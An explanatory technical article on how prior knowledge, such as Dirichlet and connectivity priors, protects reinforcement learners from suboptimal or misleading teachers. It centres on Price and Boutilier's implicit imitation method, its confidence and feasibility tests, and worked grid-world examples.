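# How prior knowledge protects reinforcement learners from misleading or suboptimal teachers

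## Learners, teachers and priors

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Trial and error is slow, so researchers often add a teacher, which can be a person, a robot or another program. The learner can watch the teacher's behaviour or receive the teacher's scores as rewards. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (Price and Boutilier, 2011; first appeared in 2003) tested the benefit of watching an expert in a maze of 25 by 25 cells. A learner on its own needed on the order of 200,000 steps to find a dependable way to the goal, while one that could watch an expert needed about 20,000.

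That expert knew the maze, but other teachers choose badly, have abilities the learner lacks, or reward the wrong thing. A learner that trusts them may end up worse off than one that never had a teacher. The learner can use its prior to guard against a bad teacher. The prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible environments, policies or rewards before seeing the current data, and these can also be wrong.

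### A nine-cell world

The standard model of a task in this field is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For example, a robot might start in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid, with a charger in the bottom right. The nine cells are the states, and the actions are moves north, south, east and west. The robot's wheels slip, so a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. These probabilities define the transition model, which gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action. Reaching the charger earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, and no other cell earns a reward.

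A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the sum of rewards that the robot can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less: a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^t of its size, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The values under the best possible policy satisfy the Bellman equation, which Price and Boutilier write in this form:

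V(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a of Σ Pr(s, a, t) · V(t), summing over next states t

A state's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the best action is likely to lead. In the cell just above the charger, the best action is south. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that cell's value is V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × V), so V ≈ 0.878. Each further move from the charger multiplies the value by 0.878 again, so the centre cell, two moves away, has a value of 0.771, and the start, four moves away, has a value of 0.594.

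All of this requires the transition model, which a reinforcement learner doesn't have at the start. A model-based learner estimates the transition probabilities from experience and solves the Bellman equation as if the estimates were right, so a mistake about one cell can distort the values of others. If the robot wrongly believes that some action leads diagonally from the centre to the charger, the centre's value rises from 0.771 to 0.878, the values of the cells that lead to the centre also rise, and the robot heads for the centre to use a move that does not exist.

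### Copying behaviour and inferring its purpose

In imitation learning, a learner copies a teacher's behaviour or uses it directly. The simplest version is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to recorded pairs of state and action. Price and Boutilier point out that this assumes the learner and teacher have the same rewards and abilities, and that the learner can see which actions the teacher took. Their own method, implicit imitation, needs only the teacher's changes of state, which the learner uses to improve its own transition model and values.

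Reward learning treats the teacher's behaviour as evidence about a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, the best-known form, looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour sensible. Suppose the teacher drives the robot along the top row and down the right-hand side to the charger. A cloned policy would move the robot east in the top row and south in the right column, but it would be no use to a robot that started in the bottom left corner. A reward learner could conclude that the charger is the goal and, if it has a transition model, plan a route there from any cell.

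A behavioural clone copies its teacher's habits, including the mistakes. However, Price and Boutilier cite work in which successful clones often outperformed their teachers because copying smoothed the teacher's performance (a "cleanup effect"). By contrast, a reward learner that treats the teacher's mistakes as deliberate choices will infer goals the teacher never had.

### How a teacher misleads

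A suboptimal teacher is one whose behaviour earns less than the best achievable reward by the learner's own standard. A misleading teacher is one whose signal, taken at face value, makes the learner's beliefs or behaviour worse. A teacher can be suboptimal without being misleading. For example, a teacher who needs six moves to reach the charger instead of four follows a route worth 0.458 instead of 0.594, but a robot that has never found the charger would still benefit from watching. Conversely, an expert can be a poor teacher to copy. Price and Boutilier cite an earlier result in which learning from perfect oracles could be disastrous because the oracles based their choices on perceptions that the learner did not have. In another result they cite, highly trained teachers who kept to a small part of the state space produced less reliable clones than teachers who made more mistakes.

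When a teacher acts badly, the usual remedies rely on information from outside the demonstrations. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) lists several: methods that need someone to label the failures, methods that tolerate a few unlabelled bad demonstrations as long as most come from experts, and methods that start with a flawed policy copied from the teacher and improve it using the true reward. Without labels, a majority of expert demonstrations or a reward signal, the learner needs another way to identify which behaviour to distrust, and prior knowledge is the obvious candidate.

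A teacher may also act well but have abilities that the learner lacks. Price and Boutilier tested this on a 10 by 10 grid with a teacher that moved north, south, east and west, and learners that could move only north, south, north-east and south-west. A learner that assumed it could duplicate every move of the teacher had some early successes but then often got stuck, repeatedly returning to moves it could not make. A learner with no teacher easily overtook it in the long run. A third learner, which tested whether it could make each of the teacher's moves, converged faster than both. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, likewise score demonstrations separately on whether the learner could carry out the behaviour and how good the behaviour is.

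A teacher may also have a different goal from the learner. How much this matters depends on where the learner's rewards come from. Price and Boutilier assume that the learner knows its own reward function, so it can still learn which moves are possible from a teacher pursuing a different goal. The learner loses this protection if the teacher supplies the rewards. For example, if a trainer awards a point whenever a robot enters the centre cell, the robot will learn to hover around the centre, and an accurate map of the floor will only help it reach the centre faster.

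These cases can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the teacher goes east twice and south once, which puts it directly above the charger, but then goes west into the centre cell, south, and back east to the charger. The teacher may have made a mistake, a barrier may block the last step south, or the teacher may have wanted something in the centre cell. A robot that is certain of the floor plan can rule out the barrier and attribute the detour to carelessness or an interest in the centre, while one that is unsure may wrongly infer a barrier and avoid a good move.

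### Beliefs as counts

For a small set of states, the usual way to write down a prior over transitions is the Dirichlet distribution, which works like a tally of imaginary observations. For each state *s* and action *a*, the learner keeps a count φ for every possible next state. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, give the density of a Dirichlet prior as proportional to the product of the terms p^(φ−1), one for each next state with probability *p*. If the learner then sees that next state *n* times, the likelihood contributes a factor p^n, and the product is a Dirichlet again with φ + n in place of φ. Updating is therefore just adding:

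new count = old count + number of times observed

expected probability of a next state = its count ÷ the sum of all counts for that state and action

In an example with invented numbers, the robot in the top left corner considers three next states possible after the action "east": the cell to the east, the same cell again (a slip), and the cell to the south (a skid). It starts with a count of 1 for each, so each has probability 1/3. In ten tries it moves east eight times and slips twice. The counts are now 9, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13, or about 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08. The robot still gives the skid an 8 per cent chance, although it has never skidded south.

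The larger the total of the starting counts, the more evidence it takes to change the learner's beliefs. Suppose that the teacher has better wheels and never slips, and that the robot adds 100 of the teacher's eastward moves to its own counts as if it had made them itself. If it starts from counts of 1, 1 and 1, it ends up believing that its own moves succeed 98 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 80 per cent. If it starts from an accurate and fairly firm prior, with 80 imaginary successes and 20 slips, its estimate is 90 per cent, so the prior roughly halves the error the teacher causes. If the prior is instead 20 successes and 80 slips, the estimate is 60 per cent, which is 20 points too low and slightly less accurate than with almost no prior. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues list as an advantage of priors that they keep a few data points from steering a learner away from the truth,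 but an inaccurate prior can also keep good data from correcting a false belief.

### Zero counts and small counts

A connectivity prior specifies which states can follow each state in one step, by setting the counts for all other transitions to zero. The model in *Bayesian modelling of visual discrimination learning in mice* (2023) has counts only for states adjacent to the current one, and each observed move adds 1 to the count for the state reached. *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (2011) starts every transition in its "Dense Worlds" with one fictitious count, but restricts the prior for its mazes to admissible transitions.

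Giving impossible moves a prior count of zero greatly increases how much the robot can learn from a few observations. Suppose it is in the middle of a floor of 100 cells and again moves east eight times in ten and slips twice. If every cell starts with a count of 1, the expected probability of moving east is 9/110, about 8 per cent, because the prior counts for impossible jumps outweigh the ten observations. If only the current cell and its eight neighbours start with a count of 1, it is 9/19, or 47 per cent. If the prior allows only the two outcomes that really occur, it is 9/12, or 75 per cent, close to the true 80. The gap between the first and last estimates widens as the number of states grows.

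Papers disagree on whether a starting count can be zero. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) requires every starting count to be positive and describes setting them all to 1 as the common choice when prior knowledge is lacking. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) requires only that the counts for each state and action add up to more than zero, and Ghavamzadeh and colleagues allow individual zeros. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the density above has no finite total when φ = 0, so a zero count means that the designer has ruled out that next state.

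If the robot then makes the move that its prior excludes, Bayes's rule divides zero by zero, because every transition model that the prior allows gives that move probability zero. No amount of data fixes this. A program could add 1 to the empty count anyway, but that would replace the prior rather than update it. A small positive starting count avoids the problem. With starting counts of 1, 1 and 0.01, the skid south has a probability of about 0.5 per cent, and a single observed skid raises it to 34 per cent.

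The standard advice in statistics is to reserve zeros for logical impossibilities, but a small positive count can leave the learner attracted to an impossible move. If the move starts with a count of 1 out of 3, its probability is still about 1 per cent after a hundred failed tries, which is enough to attract the learner if the reward behind it is large enough. The probability also falls only in states where the learner tries the action, since most Dirichlet models treat each pair of state and action separately. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 2013; first published in 1999) describes an intermediate option, a sparse prior under which the learner is also uncertain about which next states are feasible. It can then come to treat most of them as unreachable without having ruled any out at the start.

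A prior is misspecified if it gives the true environment too little probability, or none. Theoretical guarantees tend to assume that this problem does not occur. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe one such guarantee for posterior sampling, in which a learner draws an environment from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment, updates its beliefs and draws again. The guarantee covers one-step choice problems and requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the prior must give the true model a positive probability.

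Whether a zero in the prior protects the robot or harms it depends on facts the robot may not know. Suppose a teacher crosses the nine cells diagonally, in two moves, and the robot's prior has a zero for every diagonal move. If the robot's wheels cannot go diagonally, the zero prevents many failed attempts to follow the teacher. But if one of the robot's untried controls would have moved it diagonally, with the same rate of slipping, the teacher is right and the zero keeps the robot on a route worth 0.594 when one worth 0.771 was available. An assessment of any prior should therefore establish when it reduces a bad teacher's influence and when it adds an error of its own.

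## A teacher who takes a longer route than necessary

A teacher that reaches the right goal but wastes steps is perhaps the mildest kind of bad teacher. Price and Boutilier's implicit imitation method lets a learner benefit from such a teacher without committing to the teacher's route. The learner may still settle for that route if it doesn't explore enough elsewhere. A prior about which states connect can help because it limits how much better any other route could be.

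### Learning from a teacher's moves

In Price and Boutilier's set-up, the learner and the teacher (their "observer" and "mentor") move through the same states without interfering with each other. The learner knows its own rewards, even in states it has never visited. It sees the teacher move from state *s* to state *t*, but not which action the teacher took. For every action the teacher actually uses, the learner must have one with the same effects. *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, which presents an earlier version of the method, makes the stronger assumption that the learner has all of the teacher's actions.

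The learner first estimates the teacher's Markov chain, a table of how often the teacher goes from each state to each next state. If it has seen the teacher leave *s* ten times and go to *t* on eight of those occasions, it estimates Pr_m(s, t) as 0.8.

It then adds the value of doing what the teacher did to the Bellman equation as an extra option. Price and Boutilier call the result the augmented Bellman equation:

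V(s) = R_o(s) + γ · max { max over a of Σ Pr_o(s, a, t) · V(t), Σ Pr_m(s, t) · V(t) }, summing over next states t

The subscript *o* marks the learner's own rewards and transition probabilities, and *m* marks the teacher's. Recomputing a state's value with this equation is called an augmented backup.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has never tried any action in *s* and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. Its prior gives each action an equal chance of leading to any of nine cells, one with a value of 0.8 and the rest with a value of 0, so it estimates every action's value as 0.9 × 0.8 ÷ 9 = 0.08. If the teacher went to the valuable cell eight times out of ten and to worthless cells the other two, the teacher's term is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576. The robot uses the larger number, which gives it a reason to go to *s*, but it still has to learn which of its actions repeats the teacher's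 move.

The teacher's own reward does not appear in the equation. If the teacher was heading for a cell that is useless to the robot, that cell's value is zero, so the teacher's term adds nothing.

A wasteful teacher also does not make the exact solution worse. The learner can repeat the teacher's moves, so the value of doing so is a lower bound on the best value it can achieve. Wherever one of the learner's own actions is better, the maximum in the equation is the value of that action, and the teacher's value has no effect. A learner that knew every probability exactly would not need the extra term.

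Early in learning, however, the extra term can be very informative. An expert repeatedly visits the same states, while a novice spreads its experience over many states and several actions in each. The learner soon has more data on the teacher's move in a state than on any single action of its own. Price and Boutilier add a confidence test for states where data on the teacher are scarce, and a feasibility test for moves the learner cannot make. Price (2002) also derives a Bayesian version in *Accelerating reinforcement learning through imitation*.

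The learner cannot recompute every value after every step, so it must choose which ones to update. Price and Boutilier build on prioritized sweeping, an algorithm that keeps a queue of the states whose values are likely to change most. Whenever the teacher leaves a state, the learner recomputes that state's value and then a fixed number of others from the queue. This concentrates updates where the learner's estimates have just changed and where it has the most data. If the teacher and learner share some goals, it also concentrates them near rewards.

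Finally, the learner has to act. Where the teacher's term is larger, it picks the action whose estimated outcomes are closest to the teacher's:

closest action in s = the action a with the smallest value of −Σ Pr_o(s, a, t) · log Pr_m(s, t)

Price and Boutilier describe this as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, but their formula omits one of that measure's terms, so a more reliable action can score better than an exact match. If the teacher reaches *t* 80 per cent of the time and a second cell 20 per cent of the time, an action that always reaches *t* scores 0.22 and an exact match scores 0.50. The lower score wins, so the learner is given the more reliable action. This does no harm if reaching *t* serves the learner's goal.

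Early in training, the learner's estimates may rank the wrong action highest, so it also needs to explore. It follows an ε-greedy rule, picking a random action with probability ε and reducing ε over time. If ε falls slowly enough, the learner converges to the same optimal policy as it would without a teacher.

### The maze and the shortcut

Price and Boutilier tested the method on grids, using teachers that followed nearly optimal policies for their own tasks. On an open 10 by 10 grid, a learner that watched a teacher improved faster than a learner without one. The observing learner's total advantage grew when they enlarged the grid to 13 by 13. When they raised the share of misdirected moves from 10 to 40 per cent, the advantage shrank but did not disappear.

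The 25 by 25 maze was a much harder task, and watching an expert reduced the learning time about tenfold. The maze has 286 obstacles, a winding solution of 133 steps, and misleading side paths of up to 22 steps. The unaided learner did not reach the goal once in the 20,000 steps that the learner with a teacher needed. Even after the unaided learner found a dependable route, it reached the goal only about four times per 1,000 steps because it was still exploring a good deal, and reducing its exploration sooner made it learn more slowly. The learner with a teacher soon reached the goal about six times per 1,000 steps, the best possible rate, partly because its exploration decayed much faster.

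In another experiment, the learner could reach its goal by a long, safe "scenic route" or by a shortcut. The shortcut was lined with cells that sent the learner back to the start, so a novice making random moves rarely got through. The teacher regularly used the shortcut on its way to a goal of its own. A learner with this teacher and a learner without one both found the scenic route first, though the one with the teacher found it sooner. The learner with the teacher then discovered the shortcut, which almost doubled its rate of reaching the goal.

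In this experiment, the learner had the unnecessarily long route and the teacher knew a better one. The result shows that a learner can take a useful part of a teacher's path even when that path does not include the learner's goal, but not what happens when the teacher's route is worse.

Price and Boutilier note in a footnote to the experiment that if the teacher had gone through the shortcut in the opposite direction, it would have given no guidance unless the learner already knew that moves were reversible. A learner that knows this can treat each of the teacher's moves as evidence about two connections instead of one, so a correct belief about the structure of a task can make the same teacher more useful.

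A learner can also combine several teachers that are each of limited use. In each state, it picks the teacher whose move has the highest value. Price and Boutilier tested this with two teachers that had different starts and goals. The learner had to combine parts of both routes with its own exploration, but it still learned much faster than an unaided learner.

These comparisons do not test the value of a prior, because the learners with and without teachers were otherwise identical. They all began with the same connectivity prior, which gave equal counts to a cell and its eight neighbours. This prior rules out jumps across the grid but still allows diagonal moves, which most of the learners could not make.

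### Settling for the teacher's route

A learner is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually only if its exploration falls slowly. Price and Boutilier acknowledge that designers usually reduce exploration faster so that the learner can exploit what the teacher has shown it. The learner may then settle for a policy that works but is not the best. The teacher's route looks better than the alternatives because the learner has seen it succeed, and neither the learner nor the teacher has tried the others.

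Price and Boutilier also add to this bias by starting all the learner's values at zero, the lowest possible value in most of their examples, so that states on the teacher's path quickly look more attractive than unexplored ones. This speeds up learning when the teacher is good, but it makes a better route through unexplored states look worthless at first.

The chance of finding such a route can shrink quickly as ε falls. Suppose that a better route begins with three particular moves that the learner would make only at random, and that it has four actions to choose from at each step. The probability of making all three moves is (ε/4)³, which is one in 64,000 when ε is 0.1 and one in 64 million when ε is 0.01.

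Price and Boutilier reply that if a task is hard enough to call for imitation, an unaided learner would probably not have found a better policy either. Even a suboptimal teacher provides a feasible solution, which for many practical problems is better than none. The maze supports this, since the unaided learner did not reach the goal in its first 20,000 steps. The reply is weaker for easier tasks. In the shortcut experiment, the unaided learner found a working route, so a teacher that only supplied one would have saved time but would not have been necessary for success.

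Another way to reduce the bias is to stop imitating at some point. *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement* (Cheng et al., 2018) proposes LOKI, an algorithm that starts with imitation and then switches to reinforcement learning. The paper shows that LOKI can outperform a suboptimal teacher if the switching time is suitably randomised. LOKI can also converge faster than learning from scratch with a policy gradient method, which gradually adjusts a policy to increase reward.

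How much exploration a learner needs depends partly on where its best policy differs from the teacher's. Price and Boutilier call a state "disputed" if the two policies choose different actions there. They define a measure called fracture, which is the average distance from a disputed state to the nearest undisputed one:

Φ = (1 ÷ number of disputed states) × Σ over disputed states of the number of steps to the nearest undisputed state

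The distance counts only moves that the learner can make. If five disputed states are isolated from one another, each is one step from agreement and the fracture is 1. If the five form a corridor with undisputed states at both ends, the distances are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and the fracture is 1.8. The teacher's information is harder to use in the second case because the learner has to cross a longer stretch without reliable guidance.

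Four scenarios test the measure. In each, the path repeatedly splits into an upper and a lower branch, and all routes within and across the scenarios have the same length. The teacher learned in a version that penalises the lower branches, so it takes the upper ones, but the learner faces penalties on the upper branches and does best by taking the lower ones. The teacher is therefore suboptimal by the learner's standard at every split because of the penalties, not the length of its route. The table gives the number of runs, out of ten, in which the learner found its own best policy. Each row shows one value of δ, a setting that controls exploration, and a dash marks a combination with no reported result.

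| δ | Fracture 0.5 | Fracture 1.7 | Fracture 3.5 | Fracture 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | 7 | – | – | – |
| 0.005 | 9 | 0 | – | – |
| 0.001 | – | 8 | – | – |
| 0.0005 | – | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | – | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.00005 | – | – | – | 10 |
| 0.00001 | – | – | – | 10 |

Price and Boutilier label δ the "initial exploration rate" and conclude that higher fracture requires more exploration. Yet the success rates in their table rise as δ falls, which would mean that less exploration works better. The table and the conclusion agree if δ is the rate at which exploration decays, because the learner would then explore for longer when δ is smaller. They probably meant this, but nothing in the paper confirms it.

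The fracture values are also puzzling. A disputed state must be at least one step from an undisputed one, so the formula cannot give a result below 1, but the first scenario has a value of 0.5. The reported values may be averages over all states instead of only the disputed ones.

The pattern is still clear. With δ at 0.005, nine of ten runs succeeded in the least fractured scenario and none did in the next. Some smaller differences, such as seven successes versus ten in ten runs, could be chance. The table also lacks results for learners without a teacher at the same settings. Price and Boutilier tuned the scenarios to be about equally hard for a standard learner, but they warn that the penalties can trap a learner that explores too little. Some failures may therefore be due to too little exploration rather than to the teacher.

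A learner cannot calculate fracture because that requires already knowing its own best policy, so it needs another way to judge whether to look beyond the teacher's route. Price and Boutilier call states a "blind region" when the learner has neither significant experience of its own nor observations of a teacher there. Its beliefs about those states come largely from its prior.

### What a map can rule out

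Price and Boutilier suggest that part of the exploration rate reflects the learner's belief about whether the teacher's policy is good enough. A connectivity prior can provide a basis for that belief. Suppose that only the goal carries a reward, which is 1, that reaching it ends the run, and that the prior allows no route of fewer than *d* steps. Then:

value of the teacher's route ≤ best achievable value ≤ γ^d

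The lower limit comes from watching the teacher and the upper limit from the map. Random slips don't invalidate the upper limit, because they cannot bring the learner to the goal in fewer steps than the map allows.

Suppose a robot's charger is 12 cells due east across an open floor. The robot moves one cell at a time, north, south, east or west, without slipping, and the discount factor is 0.95. A teacher's 20-step route is worth 0.95^20, or about 0.36, while the best route is worth at most 0.95^12, or about 0.54. Searching for a better route could therefore add up to 0.18 to every later run, which may well justify the effort. If the teacher takes 13 steps instead, its route is worth about 0.51, and searching could add at most 0.03.

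If the robot spends a run searching and never reaches the charger, it loses the full value of following the teacher. It could recover that loss with about two runs on a 12-step route after watching the 20-step teacher, but would need 19 such runs after watching the 13-step teacher.

The map also limits where the robot has to search. Moving four rows away from the direct line and back adds eight steps, which makes the route at least as long as the teacher's 20-step route. The robot can therefore ignore everything more than three rows to either side of that line, however large the floor is.

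A flat prior offers no such help. If every cell has some chance of following every other, the robot might jump to the charger in a single step, and the upper limit is 0.95. The robot then seems to have up to 0.59 to gain over a 20-step teacher, and still up to 0.41 over a teacher that takes the ideal 12 steps, so it can't usefully tell from these limits whether the teacher is wasteful. Even a tiny positive count for the jump has this effect, so the bound depends on the prior giving impossible moves a count of exactly zero.

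A correct map can still give a limit that is far too high, because obstacles may block every short route. Price and Boutilier's maze is an extreme case. Its start and goal are in opposite corners, 24 steps apart under the prior that allows moves to all eight neighbours, or 48 for a learner that knows it has only the four compass moves. The real solution takes 133 steps. With their discount factor of 0.98, a goal worth 1 and no slipping, that solution is worth about 0.07, but the two limits are 0.62 and 0.38. A learner with a perfect teacher would therefore have reason to keep searching for a shorter route, even though the walls block them all. As it discovered the walls, it could remove blocked moves from its map, which would lower the limit.

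The bound can thus show that more searching is pointless, but not that a better route exists. It also depends on the zeros used to compute it being correct. If the map omits a door, the bound may be too low and the robot may stop searching too soon.

Researchers have used a similar idea for learners without teachers. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008), in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adapted reward shaping to learners that build a transition model. Such shaping gives the learner extra reward for moving towards states that a "potential" function marks as promising. *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model based RL* shows how to learn the potential for R-max, an algorithm that values actions optimistically until it has tried them often enough. The method assumes that unexplored ground is clear of obstacles (the "free space assumption"). The resulting potential is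 admissible, meaning it never underestimates the true value of a state. R-max requires this because an underestimate could keep it away from the best route.

Like the upper limit γ^d, the estimate keeps unexplored states attractive, but less so the further they are from the goal. A starting value of zero would not keep them attractive, and a flat prior would make them equally attractive at any distance. The shaping method does not involve a teacher, but a teacher's route could supply the lower limit. The learner would then need to explore only where the optimistic estimate exceeded that limit.

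### Evidence on structural knowledge

The reasoning above suggests that correct knowledge of a task's structure should reduce the harm from a suboptimal teacher. A direct test would give the same poor demonstrations to learners that differ only in what they know about possible moves. It would also need to repeat the comparison with good demonstrations to show whether the knowledge protects against bad teaching in particular or helps learners in general. A brief search of work up to 2026 found no such experiments, although several studies address part of the question.

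*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) reports experiments in which a large language model wrote an "advice policy", a program that recommends actions, for tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. The policy supplied demonstrations at the start and guided exploration during training. The researchers then degraded the advice in a controlled way. Learners that used it still learned faster than an unaided baseline, even when the advice was substantially suboptimal. This supports Price and Boutilier's view that a flawed teacher can be better than none, but comparing degraded advice with no advice cannot show what a better prior would contribute.

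*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows theoretically that knowing the transition model also helps a learner that receives demonstrations but no rewards and tries to perform as well as the expert. This knowledge improves the best guaranteed error rate by a factor of at least √H, where H is the number of steps in a run. The error is the learner's shortfall from the expert. If the expert takes 20 steps where 12 would do, the result concerns how closely the learner can match the 20-step performance, and doesn't protect it from learning the longer route.

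*SHaRe-RL* (2025) comes closer to showing that built-in structure can help a learner improve on its teacher. A robot learned an industrial assembly task with structure in the form of motion primitives, ready-made movements that greatly reduce the number of situations and actions it has to consider. After three hours of training that began with 20 human demonstrations, the robot succeeded in every test run and took 3.5 seconds on average. A human expert also succeeded every time but took 4.5 seconds. A reinforcement learner with human guidance but no motion primitives succeeded in 65 per cent of runs and took 7.4 seconds.

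The robot also needed reinforcement learning to become faster than the expert. When it had the primitives but only imitated its human teachers, it succeeded in 80 per cent of runs and also took 7.4 seconds. These results come from only two training runs per method. The researchers also did not compare good and bad demonstrations, so the primitives may have helped by making the problem easier to learn rather than by protecting the robot from a teacher's mistakes.

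## A wrong belief about which moves are possible

A prior that includes an impossible move can be worse than one that omits a possible move, because the learner may never stop trying the impossible one. Price and Boutilier built a task in which this could happen. The learner had to cross a 10 by 10 grid from the top left corner to a goal worth 1 in the bottom right. In the middle were four islands, each with a reward of 5 at its centre and obstacles around it. The learner could move only north, south, east and west, so it could never reach these rewards. But its prior allowed moves to all eight neighbouring cells, so it initially believed it might get in diagonally.

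A learner without a teacher soon loses this belief. Suppose it stands diagonally next to an island's centre and tries one of its four actions 91 times. The tally for that action started with one count for each of nine cells, so the island now has one count out of 100, and the estimated probability of reaching it has fallen from 11 per cent to 1 per cent. Once the learner has done this with all four actions, the island has little effect on its choices.

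A learner with a teacher also keeps a tally of the teacher's moves, starting from the same prior. In this experiment, the teacher went around the outside of the obstacles and gave no evidence about diagonal moves onto the islands. The teacher's tally for the cells beside the islands therefore stayed at one count per neighbour. The learner could not change this because it did not control where the teacher went.

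This untested guess affected the learner's values through the augmented backup, which uses the teacher's move wherever it looks better than the learner's own best action. With a discount factor of 0.9 and counting only the island's reward, the teacher's supposed move is worth 0.9 × 5 ÷ 9 = 0.5. After 91 failed tries of each action, the learner's own best action is worth 0.9 × 5 ÷ 100 = 0.045. The learner uses the larger value, however often its own actions fail. The real goal, if it is ten steps away, is worth only about 0.35.

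The learner's observations of the teacher were accurate. The error came from a guess about what the teacher would do in places it never went. The error mattered only because the guess was too high. If the guess had been too low, the learner would have used its own estimate instead.

The learner also had information that could have corrected the guess. It assumed that it could duplicate every move the teacher made, so if none of its own four actions led diagonally onto an island, the teacher's action could not do so either. But it kept separate tallies for its own actions and the teacher's, so its own failures to move diagonally never changed its guess about the teacher's move.

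### Comparing the strength of the evidence

Price and Boutilier solve this problem with a confidence test, which asks whether the learner has better evidence for the teacher's move or for its own. The test starts with the uncertainty in each transition probability. If a next state has a count of α and all the other next states together have a count of β, the variance of its probability under a Dirichlet distribution is:

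variance = αβ ÷ [(α + β)² × (α + β + 1)]

The paper prints a different formula, (α + β) ÷ [(α + β)² + (α + β + 1)], which is almost certainly a misprint with plus signs in place of multiplication. When α and β are both 1, the printed version gives a variance of 0.29, but the variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25. The standard formula gives 0.083. The printed version also depends only on the total count, so for a given total it gives an even chance the same variance as a near certainty.

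The learner then converts these variances into an uncertainty about the value of a move:

σ² = γ² × Σ variance(t) × V(t)², summing over next states t

This calculation is rough because it treats the probabilities as independent, although they must add up to 1. If every next state had the same value, the learner would know exactly what the move was worth, but the formula would still give some uncertainty. When all the values are positive, this error makes the learner too cautious about both sources.

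Finally, the learner subtracts a multiple of this uncertainty from each estimate:

lower bound = estimated value − c × σ

If the bound for the learner's own best action is higher than the bound for the teacher's move, the learner ignores the teacher in that state and does an ordinary backup. Otherwise, it uses the teacher's estimate. The learner uses the bounds only to choose a source, and keeps that source's original estimate as the value. The setting c controls how heavily this comparison penalises uncertainty.

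The table continues the example of the cell beside the island, using the standard variance formula.

| Source | Estimated value | σ | Lower bound with c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's move, never observed here | 0.50 | 0.45 | −1.74 |
| Learner's best action, 91 tries | 0.045 | 0.045 | −0.18 |

When c is 0, the learner compares the estimates directly and uses the teacher's move. When c is 5, it relies on its own experience instead, and the value of the cell drops to 0.045.

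Price and Boutilier ran the islands task with c at 0 and with c at 5. They chose five standard deviations because Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at least 96 per cent of a distribution lies within that range, whatever its shape, and Dirichlet distributions based on few observations are far from bell-shaped. The learner with c at 0 consistently got stuck among the islands. The learner with c at 5 was also drawn in at first, but the false values faded as it gained experience, and it consistently escaped. Averaged over ten runs, it did only slightly worse than a learner with no teacher.

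In this experiment, the prior caused the error, and a test for evidence protected the learner from it. A correct connectivity prior would have given the diagonal moves a count of zero, so the islands would never have attracted the learner. But the designer would have to know that diagonal moves are impossible. The test works without this knowledge because it only checks whether a belief has any observations behind it.

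The test can also reject good guidance. Suppose only one next state has any value and the learner has no data on its own actions or the teacher's, so the two lower bounds are equal. If the teacher moves once to the valuable state, the estimated probability of that move rises from 0.11 to 0.20, but its standard deviation also rises, from 0.10 to 0.12. With c at 5, the teacher's lower bound falls and the learner ignores what it has just seen. In this example, a second observation is enough to reverse this.

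### When the teacher has other abilities

If the teacher really makes a move that the learner cannot make, more observations only strengthen the case for that impossible move. The learner may have seen the teacher step east hundreds of times and be rightly confident about where that step leads, but it wrongly believes that one of its own actions does the same. Price and Boutilier point out in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning in Agents with Heterogeneous Actions* that confidence estimates do not protect against this problem.

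The remedy is a feasibility test, which compares the teacher's move with each of the learner's actions in the same state. For every possible next state, the learner divides the difference between the two estimated probabilities by a pooled standard deviation:

z = |Pr_o(s, a, t) − Pr_m(s, t)| ÷ √[(n_o σ_o² + n_m σ_m²) ÷ (n_o + n_m)]

Here *n* is the number of times the learner or the teacher has moved from *s* to *t*, and σ² is the variance of that probability. If *z* exceeds a threshold for any next state, the two actions differ. If all of the learner's actions differ from the teacher's move, the learner marks the move as infeasible and stops using it in that state.

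Testing many next states creates many chances of a false alarm, so the learner uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. It sets the threshold with Chebyshev's inequality, again because the distributions are not bell-shaped. Price and Boutilier's printed equation for this step, 2α = 1 − 1/Z², also appears to be wrong. For an error rate of 5 per cent, it gives a threshold of 1.05, whereas Chebyshev's inequality gives 4.47. A stricter error rate would make the equation's threshold even lower.

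These precautions mean that the learner may need a lot of data. With nine possible next states and an error rate of 5 per cent, the threshold rises to 13.4. Suppose that the teacher always steps east from a certain cell, that one of the learner's actions never does, and that both tallies start with a count of 1 for each next state. If the learner includes those starting counts in *n*, then *z* is 8.6 after 20 observations of each, which is below the threshold, and 15.8 after 40, which is above it. The learner needs such evidence for all four of its actions before it can dismiss the teacher's move in that one cell.

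Until then, the learner assumes it can make the move. Price and Boutilier call this assumption self-correcting. If the assumption inflates the value of a state, the learner returns there more often and collects the data it needs to reject the move.

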